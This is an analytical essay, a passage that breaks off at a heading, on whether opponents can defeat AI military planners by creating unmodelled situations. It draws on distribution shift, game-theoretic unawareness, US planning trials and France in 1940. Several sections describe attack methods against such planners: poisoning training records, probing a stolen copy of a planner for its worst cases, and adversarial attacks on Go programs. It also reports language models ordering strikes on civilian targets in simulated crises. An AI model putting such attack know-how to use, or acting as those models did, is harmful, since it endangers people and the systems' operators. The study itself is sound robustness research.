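# Deliberately Created Novelty as a Weapon Against AI War Planners

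## What the idea claims and what AI war planners learn from

Induced novelty is a proposed way of beating a military planner that relies on artificial intelligence (AI). The opponent deliberately creates a real situation that the planner has no experience or model of, through a new weapon, a new tactic or an unprecedented political move. An AI planner here means a system that proposes, compares or selects military courses of action, which are candidate plans for reaching an objective, each with its own forces, sequence and timing. Armed forces are now trying out such systems, mostly as aids to headquarters staff. The worry is that the systems' expectations come largely from past events, and an enemy can do something that has never been done before.

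The strong form of the idea is that an inventive opponent can reliably defeat a planner that learned from data by doing something outside that data. The weak form is that novelty gives the opponent a temporary advantage, because the planner's advice gets worse until the system or the people around it adjust. The strong claim is false if planners often cope with things they have never encountered. The weak claim depends on the recovery time, measured from the novelty's first effect to an effective response, and on whether the opponent can do enough damage in that time to justify the effort.

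Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, comes fairly close to the strong claim in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. He argues that predictions of enemy behaviour are based on past experience and so cannot show when or how an adversary will act unconventionally. Firms that sell planning software are at the other extreme. In *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026), writing on behalf of the contractor Scale AI about its own products, promise "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes, which would leave novelty with very little effect. The weak claim falls somewhere between these two positions.

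Gallitelli's argument is about military intelligence in general, not machines in particular. His examples, Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion of February 2022, are events that people found hard to predict. If novelty throws human staffs just as badly, AI planners are not especially vulnerable to it. Supporting the strong claim therefore requires a reason why a machine would cope worse than the officers it assists, beyond the observation that data come from the past.

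### Novelty, deception and poisoning

For example, a column of 60 supply trucks might have to get from a port to a depot near the front by tomorrow evening, with a choice of three roads. The coast highway takes five hours but crosses a bridge within range of enemy guns. The valley road takes eight hours and runs partly through a neighbouring country that is not in the war and has so far let the trucks pass. The mountain track takes fourteen hours and is out of the enemy's reach.

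Suppose the planner picks the valley. Meanwhile, the opponent has offered the neighbour ten years of cheap gas if it closes its stretch of road to military traffic and impounds whatever is on it. The neighbour accepts while the trucks are under way. The planner had correct reports that the road was open and that the valley held no enemy troops. This is induced novelty, which can work even when every observation is true.

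Deception gives false information about a familiar kind of situation. Fake radio traffic suggests that the guns have left the bridge, the planner switches to the coast highway, and the column comes under fire. Shelling at a bridge is an ordinary event in military data sets, so the planner is wrong only about the facts of that night. A similar error occurred without an enemy on 9 November 1979, when a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The command existed to detect missile attacks, so checking the facts was enough to correct the error, but it would not have helped the trucks in the valley.

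Data poisoning starts earlier and corrupts what the system learns. Someone with access to the convoy records alters them months in advance so that the coast highway looks safe, and the planner learns to treat it as safe. Records can also be wrong without enemy interference. In Vietnam, as Gallitelli recalls, American units exaggerated their counts of enemy dead to please their superiors, and any model fitted to those counts would have reproduced the exaggeration.

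A real opponent will mix these methods. For example, a new weapon usually does the most harm if nobody has heard of it before its first use, and keeping it secret may take some lying. But induced novelty would still work even if the defender had removed every falsehood from the planner's inputs and training data.

### Where a planner's expectations come from

Whether the closed road counts as new depends on the planner, because planners get their expectations from quite different places.

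A model fitted to historical records might start from a table of past convoys that gives each one's road, season, escort, distance to the enemy, hours taken and trucks lost. Analysts choose the numbers in a formula so that it reproduces those outcomes as closely as possible, then use the formula to estimate the outcome of tonight's run. If no neighbour closed the road during the years the table covers, the formula contains nothing about closures. Analysts were fitting models this way well before modern AI. Gallitelli describes the work of Christopher Lawrence, who used a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 to study how force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates bear on the outcome. Lawrence built on the work of Colonel Trevor Dupuy, whose equations also try to account for morale, leadership and surprise, which critics think are too intangible to support predictions.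 Although 752 battles is a lot for a historian, it is very few for a machine-learning model. The most recent is also 35 years old, so none of them involved the small armed drones now common in Ukraine.

An agent trained by self-play can do without records. Programmers write a simulator that contains the roads, the guns and the trucks, and two copies of a learning program play against each other, one moving the convoy and the other hunting it, over perhaps millions of simulated nights. After each game the program adjusts to favour the choices that won. The convoy side would probably learn to vary its route, since a predictable column gets ambushed, and it might find tricks that no transport officer has tried. The simulator, rather than history, limits this planner's experience. The hunting side can only take actions that the programmers put in, and paying off the neighbour is not one of them.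 That makes it an unmodelled move, which is an action open to the real opponent but missing from the planner's list of possible actions.

Search over an engineered model need not involve any learning. Engineers write down the road network, the travel times and the risks, and an algorithm looks for the plan with the lowest cost. A simple version of the cost would be:

cost = hours on the road + w × expected number of trucks lost

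The weight w is the number of hours of delay the commander would accept to save one truck. Suppose the engineers expect to lose six trucks on the coast, one in the valley and none in the mountains. With w = 1 the totals are 11, 9 and 14, so the algorithm picks the valley. With w = 0.25 they are 6.5, 8.25 and 14, so it picks the coast. The arithmetic is exact, but the engineers supplied all the expectations in it. If none of them included the possibility that a government could close the valley road, the algorithm treats the road as permanently open. Once somebody knows what happened, the repair is quick. They delete the valley road and run the search again with w = 1, and the algorithm picks the coast highway.

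A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, gets its expectations from text. Developers train it to predict the next words in an enormous body of writing, then tune it to follow instructions. It drafts a plan in words from the order, a description of the roads and some doctrine. States have closed borders to other countries' armies many times, and people have written about it, so a language model may well list the neighbour's consent as a risk. The gas deal is therefore new to the other planners but perhaps not to this one. Whether a situation is novel depends on the planner, so an opponent who wants to exploit novelty has to guess what the other side's planner has already encountered.

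Language models trained on a wide range of text still have weaknesses. Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division spent a year working language models into its staff sections, told reporters that such models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports that the brigade did not use them to develop courses of action. This is one commander's experience with one set of tools, not a controlled test, but it bears directly on the convoy task because planning a route requires spatial reasoning.

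Language models also don't share one set of expectations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three off-the-shelf models through 90 simulated crises and counted the strikes they ordered on civilian targets. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have since replaced both, and the simulations did not test novelty. Still, the gap suggests that knowing a language model learned from text is not enough to predict what it will propose in a war.

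### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem these planners face distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. A single input or situation is out of distribution when it was absent from the training data or very improbable given that data.

The shift takes two main forms, and a little notation separates them. Write x for the situation as the planner receives it (the road, the weather, the escort, the known enemy positions) and y for what then happens to the column. The probability of seeing a given situation together with a given outcome splits into two factors:

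P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each situation occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is in a given situation. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

Suppose an army has records only of summer convoys and is now fighting its first winter campaign. Snowbound roads, which are absent from the records, now make up half of all cases, so P(x) has changed. Snow still slows trucks as it always did, so P(y | x) is the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

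Now suppose the opponent brings in drones that can find and hit vehicles at night. The column drives the coast highway at the same hour and with the same escort as on 200 earlier nights, but it now loses thirty trucks in a hundred instead of two. The planner's inputs still describe a familiar situation, but the likely outcome has changed. This change in P(y | x) is usually called concept shift or concept drift.

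A change in consequences is generally harder to notice than a change in inputs. Snow appears in the inputs as an unfamiliar value, but with the night drones every input looks normal until the losses appear. The gas deal is similar because the road and the reports were the same as on every earlier trip.

Distribution shift can happen without an enemy, such as when winter arrives, and it does not always matter. If the opponent repaints its vehicles in a colour absent from the planner's data and the outcome of the fight stays the same, the change is only a nuisance novelty. To induce a useful novelty, the opponent has to find a change that is unfamiliar to the planner and also affects who wins.

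### Systems in use and on trial in late 2026

Most of the public evidence is American. The US systems on public record advise staffs rather than command troops, and the officers who run the trials say so explicitly.

Thunderforge is, on paper, the most ambitious of these systems. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the project to a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and the arms maker Anduril. Drinkall, citing the unit's announcements, describes a system meant to draft operations plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically, starting with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The design combines language models with simulations and with wargames between software agents, so it would draw its expectations from several of the sources above. Tadross and Jonker say that its agents "will be designed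 to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test a plan, which is again a company claim about a future capability. Such simulations could help considerably in estimating the convoy's travel times, but they would not by themselves include the neighbour's interest in cheap gas.

The Army's research laboratory built COA-GPT, which uses generative AI and military doctrine to generate and compare courses of action. Leaders can convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as an experimental testbed. The Army took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The laboratory says it aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, and its programme manager says "we are not replacing Soldiers with AI".

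The US Air Force has published the most numbers. Since 2025 it has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build tools for battle managers within a couple of weeks and compare crews with and without them. In the first round, the tools sped up decisions seven-fold and tripled the number of valid solutions, according to Air Force figures reported by Breaking Defense.

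The second round, in the summer of 2025, involved matching weapon systems to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The department rated the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports his comparison of ten seconds for a machine's plan with 16 minutes for a human's, a speed-up of about 100 times, though Breaking Defense (2025) put it at about 400. Claude added that the machine's plans were not necessarily viable. Some proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

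A planner's gaps can involve ordinary conditions as well as exotic ones. Some of these tools, in effect, did not model cloud cover, although air forces have always flown in it, so an opponent could have gained an advantage simply by waiting for a cloudy day.

DASH 3 moved on to complete courses of action, such as a bomber's approach with its refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an account from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that the best of them reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". Human crews took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. One participating officer called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted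 the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers entered airfield closures and delays by hand.

Later rounds have added little about quality. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports an early trend towards faster decisions in a larger follow-on held in May 2026, but the analysis is still under way. ExecutiveGov's article on the most recent sprint, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, concentrates on teamwork between the Air Force and the Space Force and on how the services buy software. The published DASH scores measure speed, quantity and validity on problems that the organisers set. They do not measure how a tool fares against an opponent who studies it and then does something its developers left out, so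 they are not evidence for or against the strong claim.

Army headquarters have also been experimenting with AI. In a 2026 exercise on defending NATO's eastern flank, V Corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* compares to a digital spotter. On 20 October 2026 the Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested emerging AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. Eurasia Review mentions this exercise in passing and gives no results.

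The harm a novelty could do through any of these systems depends on how closely people check the output. The strong claim would apply most strongly under full deference, where commanders carry out the AI planner's recommendations without independent judgment. None of the American trials works that way, and Claude expects to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future". But the volume of output makes close review difficult. An officer who spent one minute on each of a single vendor's 6,000 solutions from DASH 2 would need a hundred hours to review one hour's work. Tadross and Jonker argue that commanders should stop reviewing every packet of data and set the strategic intent instead, which they call being "on the loop". A commander working this way could keep the final decision and still approve many plans that nobody had read closely.

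Bell's brigade divided the work differently at its April 2026 exercise in Louisiana. Language models helped with mission analysis and writing orders, and the staff worked out the courses of action themselves. By Bell's account, the battalions had their orders 72 hours early and spent the time rehearsing and adding obstacles. The defence then held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

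## How a new situation makes a planner fail

Before making a recommendation to the commander, an AI planner has to identify what the incoming reports describe, estimate what the enemy wants, generate options, score them and assign a confidence level to the best one. Each step uses the results of the one before it, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the recommendation. The convoy that the neighbouring country impounded on the valley road is a useful example because every report the planner received was true.

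### From the first report to the recommendation

Suppose a planner sorts every convoy halt into one of four categories, which its developers took from old convoy logs: breakdown, traffic, weather and ambush. If a convoy is stopped at a barrier because a government has just changed its mind, none of the categories fits, so the planner records the halt as traffic, the closest match. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same error in image recognition. A system with a fixed set of classes will label a new disease in a medical scan, or a new species in a wildlife photograph, as one of the classes it already has.

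A traffic jam gives the planner no reason to change its estimate of the enemy. It compares enemy movements with the few goals in its model of the opponent, such as destroying the column or seizing the bridge. The guns on the coast haven't moved, so it still estimates that the enemy is waiting by the coast highway. If the enemy's energy minister visited the neighbour's capital last week, the planner doesn't receive that as input. A human analyst might work backwards from the puzzling halt to something that would explain it. This is abduction, which *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, calls the most commonly used sort of inference in intelligence.

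The planner can then propose only actions that its developers gave it. If these are all road movements, it can respond to a traffic jam by suggesting waiting, or sending the next column two hours later. It can't suggest sending an envoy with a better offer for the neighbour, though that would be more useful. The same limit applies to a tool that produces thousands of options an hour, as two did in the Air Force's DASH 2 trial.

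*Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of the research, mentions wargaming as a way to reveal weak points in a course of action before anyone carries it out, but a wargame only reveals weaknesses to moves that are in the game. If the valley road is always open in the simulation, more runs give a more precise estimate for the wrong road. With a success rate of 90% over 10,000 independent runs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, but this measures only random variation within the simulator.

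An omitted event can matter even if it is unlikely. In the cost formula from the convoy example, with one truck worth one hour of delay, the valley scored 9 and the coast 11. Losing all sixty trucks would raise the valley's score to 68. A closure probability above about 3.4% would therefore make the coast the better choice.

The planner's confidence can stay high through all of this because the usual measures of confidence are internal to its model. A classifier typically gives each category i a raw score s and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

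p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summing over all the categories j

If traffic, breakdown, weather and ambush score 4, 1, 0 and 0, traffic gets 92%. If every score were 10 lower, as might happen with a halt that resembled nothing in the logs, traffic would still get 92%, because only the differences between scores affect the result. The 92% compares traffic only with breakdown, weather and ambush, but it is easy to misread as "almost certainly traffic".

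Comparing the answers of several models may not help much either. If they were all trained on the same logs, and those logs contain no closure, their answers will probably match. A model's good record is also weak evidence once the situation has changed. In a fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine, an officer facing an unprecedented situation vouches for an AI system called ARGUS because it was almost always right in training. Gallitelli retells an older story, which he calls apocryphal, about a computer that was given all the available data on the Vietnam War. Asked on a Friday when the Americans would win, it had answered by Monday that they had won in 1965.

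A planner's confidence doesn't always stay high in a new situation. Software can flag an unfamiliar input such as snow, and a planner that compares expected with actual arrival times would detect the missing trucks within hours. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, argues that judging a model by its reliability works reasonably well when the model classifies objects or summarises information, but less well when it generates plans or predicts enemy behaviour. For those tasks, according to the article, it matters more whether the people and the machine can adapt together.

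### Eight kinds of novelty

Some novelties do far more damage than others. From 2019 to 2023, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran SAIL-ON, a programme on AI that can cope with new situations. Its researchers drew up a hierarchy of eight types of novelty. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applied this hierarchy to a simulated air strike called Scenario Zero.

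In Scenario Zero, an AI agent controls a blue fighter jet that has to destroy a red ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds while the missiles' range stays constant, but when the range increases, the missiles shoot down the jet. Because the agent doesn't recognize that anything has changed, it keeps sending more aircraft, which the missiles also destroy. Chadwick and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, not a measured result.

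| Level | Type | What is new | Examples from Scenario Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects | Things with no will of their own | Civilian towns or embassies near the target; terrain that blocks the view |
| 2 | Agents | Actors, or what they are like | Missiles with a longer range; extra launchers; an armed defender at the store |
| 3 | Actions | How an outside actor behaves | A launcher becomes mobile; a launcher turns out to be a decoy |
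| 4 | Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A launcher sits closer to a no-fire site; a broken sensor sends the jet no data |
| 5 | Interactions | Changing behaviour that affects several things | A mobile launcher closes in on the jet; a compromised sensor sends false data |
| 6 | Environment or rules | Constraints on everyone | No-fire zones for all sides; a delay between the order to fire and the shot |
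| 7 | Goals | What an outside actor wants | Launchers stop defending the store and hunt the jet |
| 8 | Events | Changes that no actor deliberately caused | An enemy fighter appears halfway through the mission |

The sixth level was called "rules" when Chadwick and colleagues wrote, but Holder and colleagues call it "environment" in the final version. Higher levels are more complex in a sense, but Chadwick and colleagues say they are not necessarily harder to detect or adapt to. They also concede that Scenario Zero is too simple to offer many meaningful examples of the top three levels.

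The boundaries between the levels are fairly loose. The closure of the valley road could count as a new constraint on everyone who uses it (level 6) or as the arrival of a new actor, the neighbour (level 2). The decoy and the false sensor data are deception as well as novelty. The enemy fighter is an odd choice for the last level, since the red side presumably sent it. If events are changes that nobody intends, an attacker can't cause them and can only wait for them to happen.

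Real campaigns tend to combine several types. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of NATO's 1999 air war against Serbia. Serbian troops were better equipped and more steadfast than NATO expected. Their missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets hard to find. The Serbs also used radar emission control, limiting the signals that would have given away their missile batteries.

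Many changes fit the table but are only nuisance novelties. Suppose an agent's model limits missiles to a range of 50 km, and the agent meets one that flies 51 km. Chadwick and colleagues accept that this is technically novel but expect it to have little effect in most cases. The defender's plan works as well as before, so the attacker has spent money on a better missile and gained nothing. If the missile frightened the defender into calling off the strike, the attacker would gain something, but the change would then no longer be a nuisance novelty.

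Whether the extra kilometre matters depends on the defender's route. A jet that keeps 60 km away from the launchers can ignore it. But a planner that minimises fuel will tend to send the jet along the edge of the 50 km circle, because staying further out has no benefit in its model, and the extra kilometre could then lead to the loss of the aircraft. Hard optimisation removes safety margins that appear useless in the model. By contrast, Holder and colleagues report that some SAIL-ON agents with no ability to adapt still coped with a novelty, because their method didn't depend on the detail that had changed.

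### What the attacker has to work out

An attacker who wants to exploit novelty has an optimisation problem too. Write p for the plan that the defender's planner will choose. Write S for the set of situations that the attacker can actually create with the money, time and technology it has. L(p, s) is the defender's loss when plan p meets situation s. The attacker is looking for

s\* = the situation s in S that makes L(p, s) largest

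and if the options differ much in price, it should subtract the cost of creating each one.

On an ordinary night, the defender expects to lose one truck on the valley road. Repainting the enemy's guns leaves the loss at one, and so does mining the coast highway, because the trucks aren't on it. A new missile that could reach the valley might destroy forty trucks, but if the opponent doesn't have one, it isn't in S. With the gas deal, the defender loses all sixty trucks, and the deal is within the opponent's means, so on losses alone it is the opponent's best choice.

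The attacker wants the largest loss, and the formula has no term for novelty. Sometimes a familiar situation will produce that loss, as cloud cover might have done against the Air Force's tools. Novelty helps the attacker only because a planner's worst mistakes may occur in situations it has no data on.

The attacker also has to guess p. If it thinks the trucks have a 70% chance of taking the valley and a 30% chance of taking the coast, the expected gain from the deal falls from 59 extra trucks to about 41. A stolen copy of the planner would help greatly, because the attacker could test thousands of situations on it and keep those the planner handled worst. Holder and colleagues warn that adversaries can now use AI systems to find weaknesses in existing ones, and they give a set of attacks on strong Go programs as their example of novel adversary behaviour.

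### Moves that are missing from the game

A developer might reply that the planner has already faced a determined opponent, because it trained against one. The usual measure here is exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a fixed strategy. For a strategy σ in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

exploitability(σ) = [largest value of u(b, σ) for any b in B] − v

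where B is the opponent's list of moves, u is the opponent's payoff and v is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. An exploitability of zero is a strong guarantee. It means that no move in B, however clever, does better than v against σ.

A real opponent picks from a longer list, B′, which contains everything in B plus moves that nobody modelled. The best move in B′ is at least as good for the opponent as the best move in B, and could be far better. The calculation on B puts no limit on how much better.

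The following example uses invented numbers. A defender can place its forces forward on the North or South road, or keep them in a central reserve. Each entry is the probability that the defence holds.

| Defender's choice | Attack in the North | Attack in the South | Attack by an unmodelled third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard North | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Guard South | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Toss a coin between them | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
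| Central reserve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The planner's model contains only the two attacks on the known roads. In that game, the coin toss holds with probability (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6 whichever road the enemy attacks, and its exploitability is zero. The reserve holds with probability 0.5 on either road, so an optimiser discards it as strictly worse.

Now let q be the probability that the attack comes by the third route. The coin toss holds with probability

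0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.6 − 0.4q

which drops below the reserve's 0.5 once q is greater than 0.25. Against an enemy who is certain to use the third route, the "unexploitable" strategy holds one time in five and the reserve holds half the time. If the engineers add the third route to the model and solve the game again, assuming that the enemy picks its route to do the most damage, the answer goes from never using the reserve to always using it.

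The example favours the reserve by assuming that it does equally well against every attack, including one along a route nobody had thought of. A real reserve needs roads and fuel to move, and an inventive attacker could target those instead.

Game theorists call the defender's condition unawareness. Standard game theory lets players be uncertain about many things, but it assumes that they know which moves are possible. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, drop this assumption, and one of their motivating cases is a military technology that the enemy doesn't know about. In their opening example, player A can end the game at once, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to B. A knows of only one reply B could make, and it would leave A with 0, so A ends the game. But B has another reply, and if A had known that B would make it, A would have passed.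 The ordinary equilibrium, in which A passes, is therefore a poor prediction of what A will do.

Halpern and Rêgo solve this by describing a separate game for each player's view of the situation. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which each player makes the best response within the game it believes is the real one. This is a problem for a war planner, because the coin-tossing defender could be playing flawlessly in its two-road game while the enemy plays in a three-road game.

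A planner that is unaware of a move can behave differently from one that knows about the move but gives it a probability of zero. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows this with an example in which a decision-maker chooses between two policies on the advice of an expert who shares her interests and would be heavily penalised for lying. The expert recommends a policy that makes sense only in a state of the world the decision-maker wasn't expecting. If she knew about that state but had given it a probability of zero, she can reason that the expert wouldn't lie, conclude that the state must be real and follow the advice. If she was unaware of the state, she can't see how the advice could make sense, so she concludes that the expert is irrational and sticks with the wrong policy. In the convoy case, a planner with no concept of a closure might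 likewise dismiss a border guard's accurate warning as a faulty report.

A partial remedy is for the planner to include a placeholder for moves it can't describe. Halpern and Rêgo let a player add such a "virtual move" for the opponent to its model of the game. The player then roughly estimates how things would go after that move, much as a chess program stops searching at some depth and estimates who is ahead. A defender could add a "something else" column to the table above, with guesses of 0.2 for forward deployments and 0.5 for the reserve. It would then have a reason to keep the reserve without having identified the third route. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that knowing it may have missed something might also encourage a side to seek peace or to delay a decision until it has learned more. The method's weakness is that it relies on guesses. Nobody has data on how often unimagined attacks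 occur, and a defender who sets q, the probability of such an attack, too high will hold everything in reserve and do worse against ordinary attacks.

Attackers can be unaware of things too. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2020) gives an example in which Alice has a secret action and assumes that Bob doesn't know about it. She expects him to play for an outcome worth 3 to each of them, and hopes to get 4 by using her secret action. But Bob has found out about the action and knows that Alice hasn't realised this. He prepares his best reply, which leaves Alice with 0 and Bob with 1. If both had known what the other knew, each would have got 2. An attacker who bases a campaign on a new weapon is in much the same position as Alice if the defender has learned about it without the attacker realising.

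### Whether command needs another kind of reasoning

Engineers can add a missing route or category once they know about it. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, think there is a more basic problem that no amount of data or computing power will solve. Their argument depends on the difference between induction, which generalises from observed cases, and abduction. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* summarises the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of abduction, in which someone notices a surprising fact and proposes a hypothesis that, if true, would explain it. The hypothesis may well be wrong, so it has to be tested afterwards by deduction and experiment.

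Hunter and Bowen argue that war by its nature requires abductive decisions, because commanders can't infer the answer from earlier cases. They say that machine learning relies on induction and that neither form of logic can replace the other. They conclude that AI will be of limited use in command, at both the tactical and strategic levels. In the convoy example, induction from the logs attributes the halt to traffic, because traffic caused most earlier halts. Concluding that somebody has bought the neighbour requires an explanation that isn't in the logs.

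The argument that a new situation makes a planner fail is strong for planners fitted to historical records. It also applies fairly well to planners trained by self-play, where every case comes from one simulator. In a note on AlphaDogfight, a 2020 contest in simulated air combat, Hunter and Bowen cite a finding that the AI fell for a simpler threat after becoming too used to complex ones.

The argument about induction fits search less well, because a search algorithm doesn't rely on past cases. It can find the danger on the third route without data on any past attack there, but only if the route is on its map, because it can't add a missing route. So a search planner does have the limitation that Hunter and Bowen describe, but the cause is its fixed model rather than a reliance on induction.

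Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, observes that both hand-built and learned expertise fail in situations where they are incomplete or wrong. He proposes an agent that monitors its surroundings for anomalies, generates hypotheses about their causes, selects among them and repairs its own model. For example, if an underwater vehicle keeps veering to the right, the agent might consider a cross current or a misaligned propeller. This looks a lot like abduction, and Langley notes that researchers had already studied each of these abilities separately but had not combined them in one system. A defender of Hunter and Bowen could fairly answer that picking from a list of known faults is easier than thinking of one that isn't on the list.

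Language models are the hardest case for Hunter and Bowen's argument. A model may have learned about border closures from text, so if asked why sixty trucks had fallen silent at a friendly frontier, it could well include the right answer among its suggestions. Even if the model is only recombining old material, officers also get their ideas from what they have read and lived through, and nobody concludes that they can't form new hypotheses. Learning by induction doesn't settle which inferences a system can carry out afterward, so this step in the argument needs more support. The article also appeared in 2023, before developers began training language models to work through a problem at length before answering.

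Hunter and Bowen's second argument is about undecidability, which they call in their notes "the biggest hurdle we identify" for military AI. A problem is undecidable when no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, and they cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to contain such problems. If a card game contains them, war presumably does too. This argument seems too weak, because undecidability only rules out a method that is right every time. A commander needs a plan that is good enough for the situation at hand, and there is no reason to think that human generals can solve undecidable problems either.

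Even a planner that can produce new explanations has to produce roughly the right one. In one version of Heifetz and colleagues' example, the surprised decision-maker comes up with a new theory that the expert's interests are opposed to hers. The theory explains the strange advice, but it is false, and she picks the wrong policy. The staff face a similar difficulty if a language model offers twenty explanations for the silent trucks, because someone still has to choose between them before the next column leaves the port.

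## France in 1940 and how far novelty explains the defeat

Unlike the made-up examples of the convoy and the two-road defence, the German conquest of France in May and June 1940 is a real case of a staff planning from experience while its enemy did something else. In six weeks, Germany beat France, Belgium and the Netherlands and drove the British army off the continent. Its main attack came through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills that the French command considered a poor route for a large army. Much like an AI planner, the French staff predicted the enemy's course of action, chose its own to match and committed its forces.

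The defeat supports the strong claim only if the French could not have modelled the attack. If they knew about the route and the method but gave them too little weight, a planner with complete data could make the same mistake.

### The plan to meet the Germans in Belgium

A direct attack from Germany would have meant heavy losses at the Maginot Line, a belt of forts running from Switzerland to the Luxembourg frontier. The French therefore expected the Germans to come through central Belgium, as in 1914. The Ardennes lay between the forts and the Belgian plain. The river Meuse ran behind the Ardennes, through the French town of Sedan.

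In *Trying Not to Lose It*, Shuster (2023) compares three versions of a plan by General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied supreme commander, to meet the Germans in Belgium. Plan E, from September 1939, would have taken the Allies to the river Escaut and kept much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. In November, Plan D moved the line 65 to 95 kilometres further east, to the river Dyle, and put the whole Seventh Army at the line's northern end. The Breda variant of March 1940 sent that army another 48 kilometres, into the Netherlands. By then France had assigned its mobile reserve to the part of the front furthest from Sedan.

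Gamelin's main reason for advancing into the Low Countries was that he needed the Belgian and Dutch divisions. In May 1940 the Allies had 151 divisions against Germany's 135, but only 119 without the 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch ones. Gamelin thought he had to link up with those divisions to gain their help, and he also worried that Britain might leave the war if Germany took the Low Countries. Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe (1985) similarly found, in *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940*, that available resources shaped the war plans of the 1930s more than any assessment of the threat.

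So the plan was only partly based on a forecast of where the Germans would attack. General Alphonse Georges, Gamelin's subordinate, objected that the Germans might make their main effort in the centre and that the Breda variant took away his reserves. Gamelin answered that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question, which may have been a good argument about allies but did not make an attack in the centre less likely.

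### How the German plan changed

For several months the French forecast was right. The first three German drafts, written between October 1939 and January 1940, put the main attack in Belgium, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018). On 10 January a German officer was flying to Cologne with the latest version when his plane came down in Belgium by mistake, and Belgian soldiers seized most of the papers before he could burn them. An article on HistoryNet argues that Germany would almost certainly have carried out the old plan without this accident. Shuster credits the change more to Hitler, who found the old plan too predictable, and to General Erich von Manstein, who wanted to strike the weak French centre. By the time Gamelin issued the Breda variant on 12 March, the Germans had already moved their main effort south.

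On 10 May one German army group invaded the Netherlands and northern Belgium, and the Allies advanced to meet it. The Allied plan worked fairly well against the attack it was designed to stop. French tanks fought a large and costly battle at Hannut, and the French held their line at Gembloux on 14 and 15 May. Meanwhile another army group took most of the German armoured divisions through the Ardennes. General Heinz Guderian's tanks reached Sedan on the afternoon of 12 May, and German troops crossed the Meuse the next day. By 21 May they had cut off the best Allied forces in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

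Historians differ on whether Germany meant the northern attack as bait. The historian Julian Jackson, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, compares it to a matador's cloak, while Jacobsen and colleagues call the deception unintended. Either way, it was a real attack by a full-strength force, every report of it was true, and it confirmed what the French already believed.

The Germans had no great advantage in numbers. France had 3,254 tanks on the north-eastern front against 2,439 German ones, and the best French models had thicker armour and better guns. In the air, France owned 4,360 combat aircraft to Germany's 3,270, but only about a quarter of the French total was in operational units on the Western Front. The imbalance that mattered was local. Ng points out in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”* that three of the worst French reserve divisions stood exactly where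 the main attack fell, and thinks placing them there probably lost France the war.

### What the French already knew

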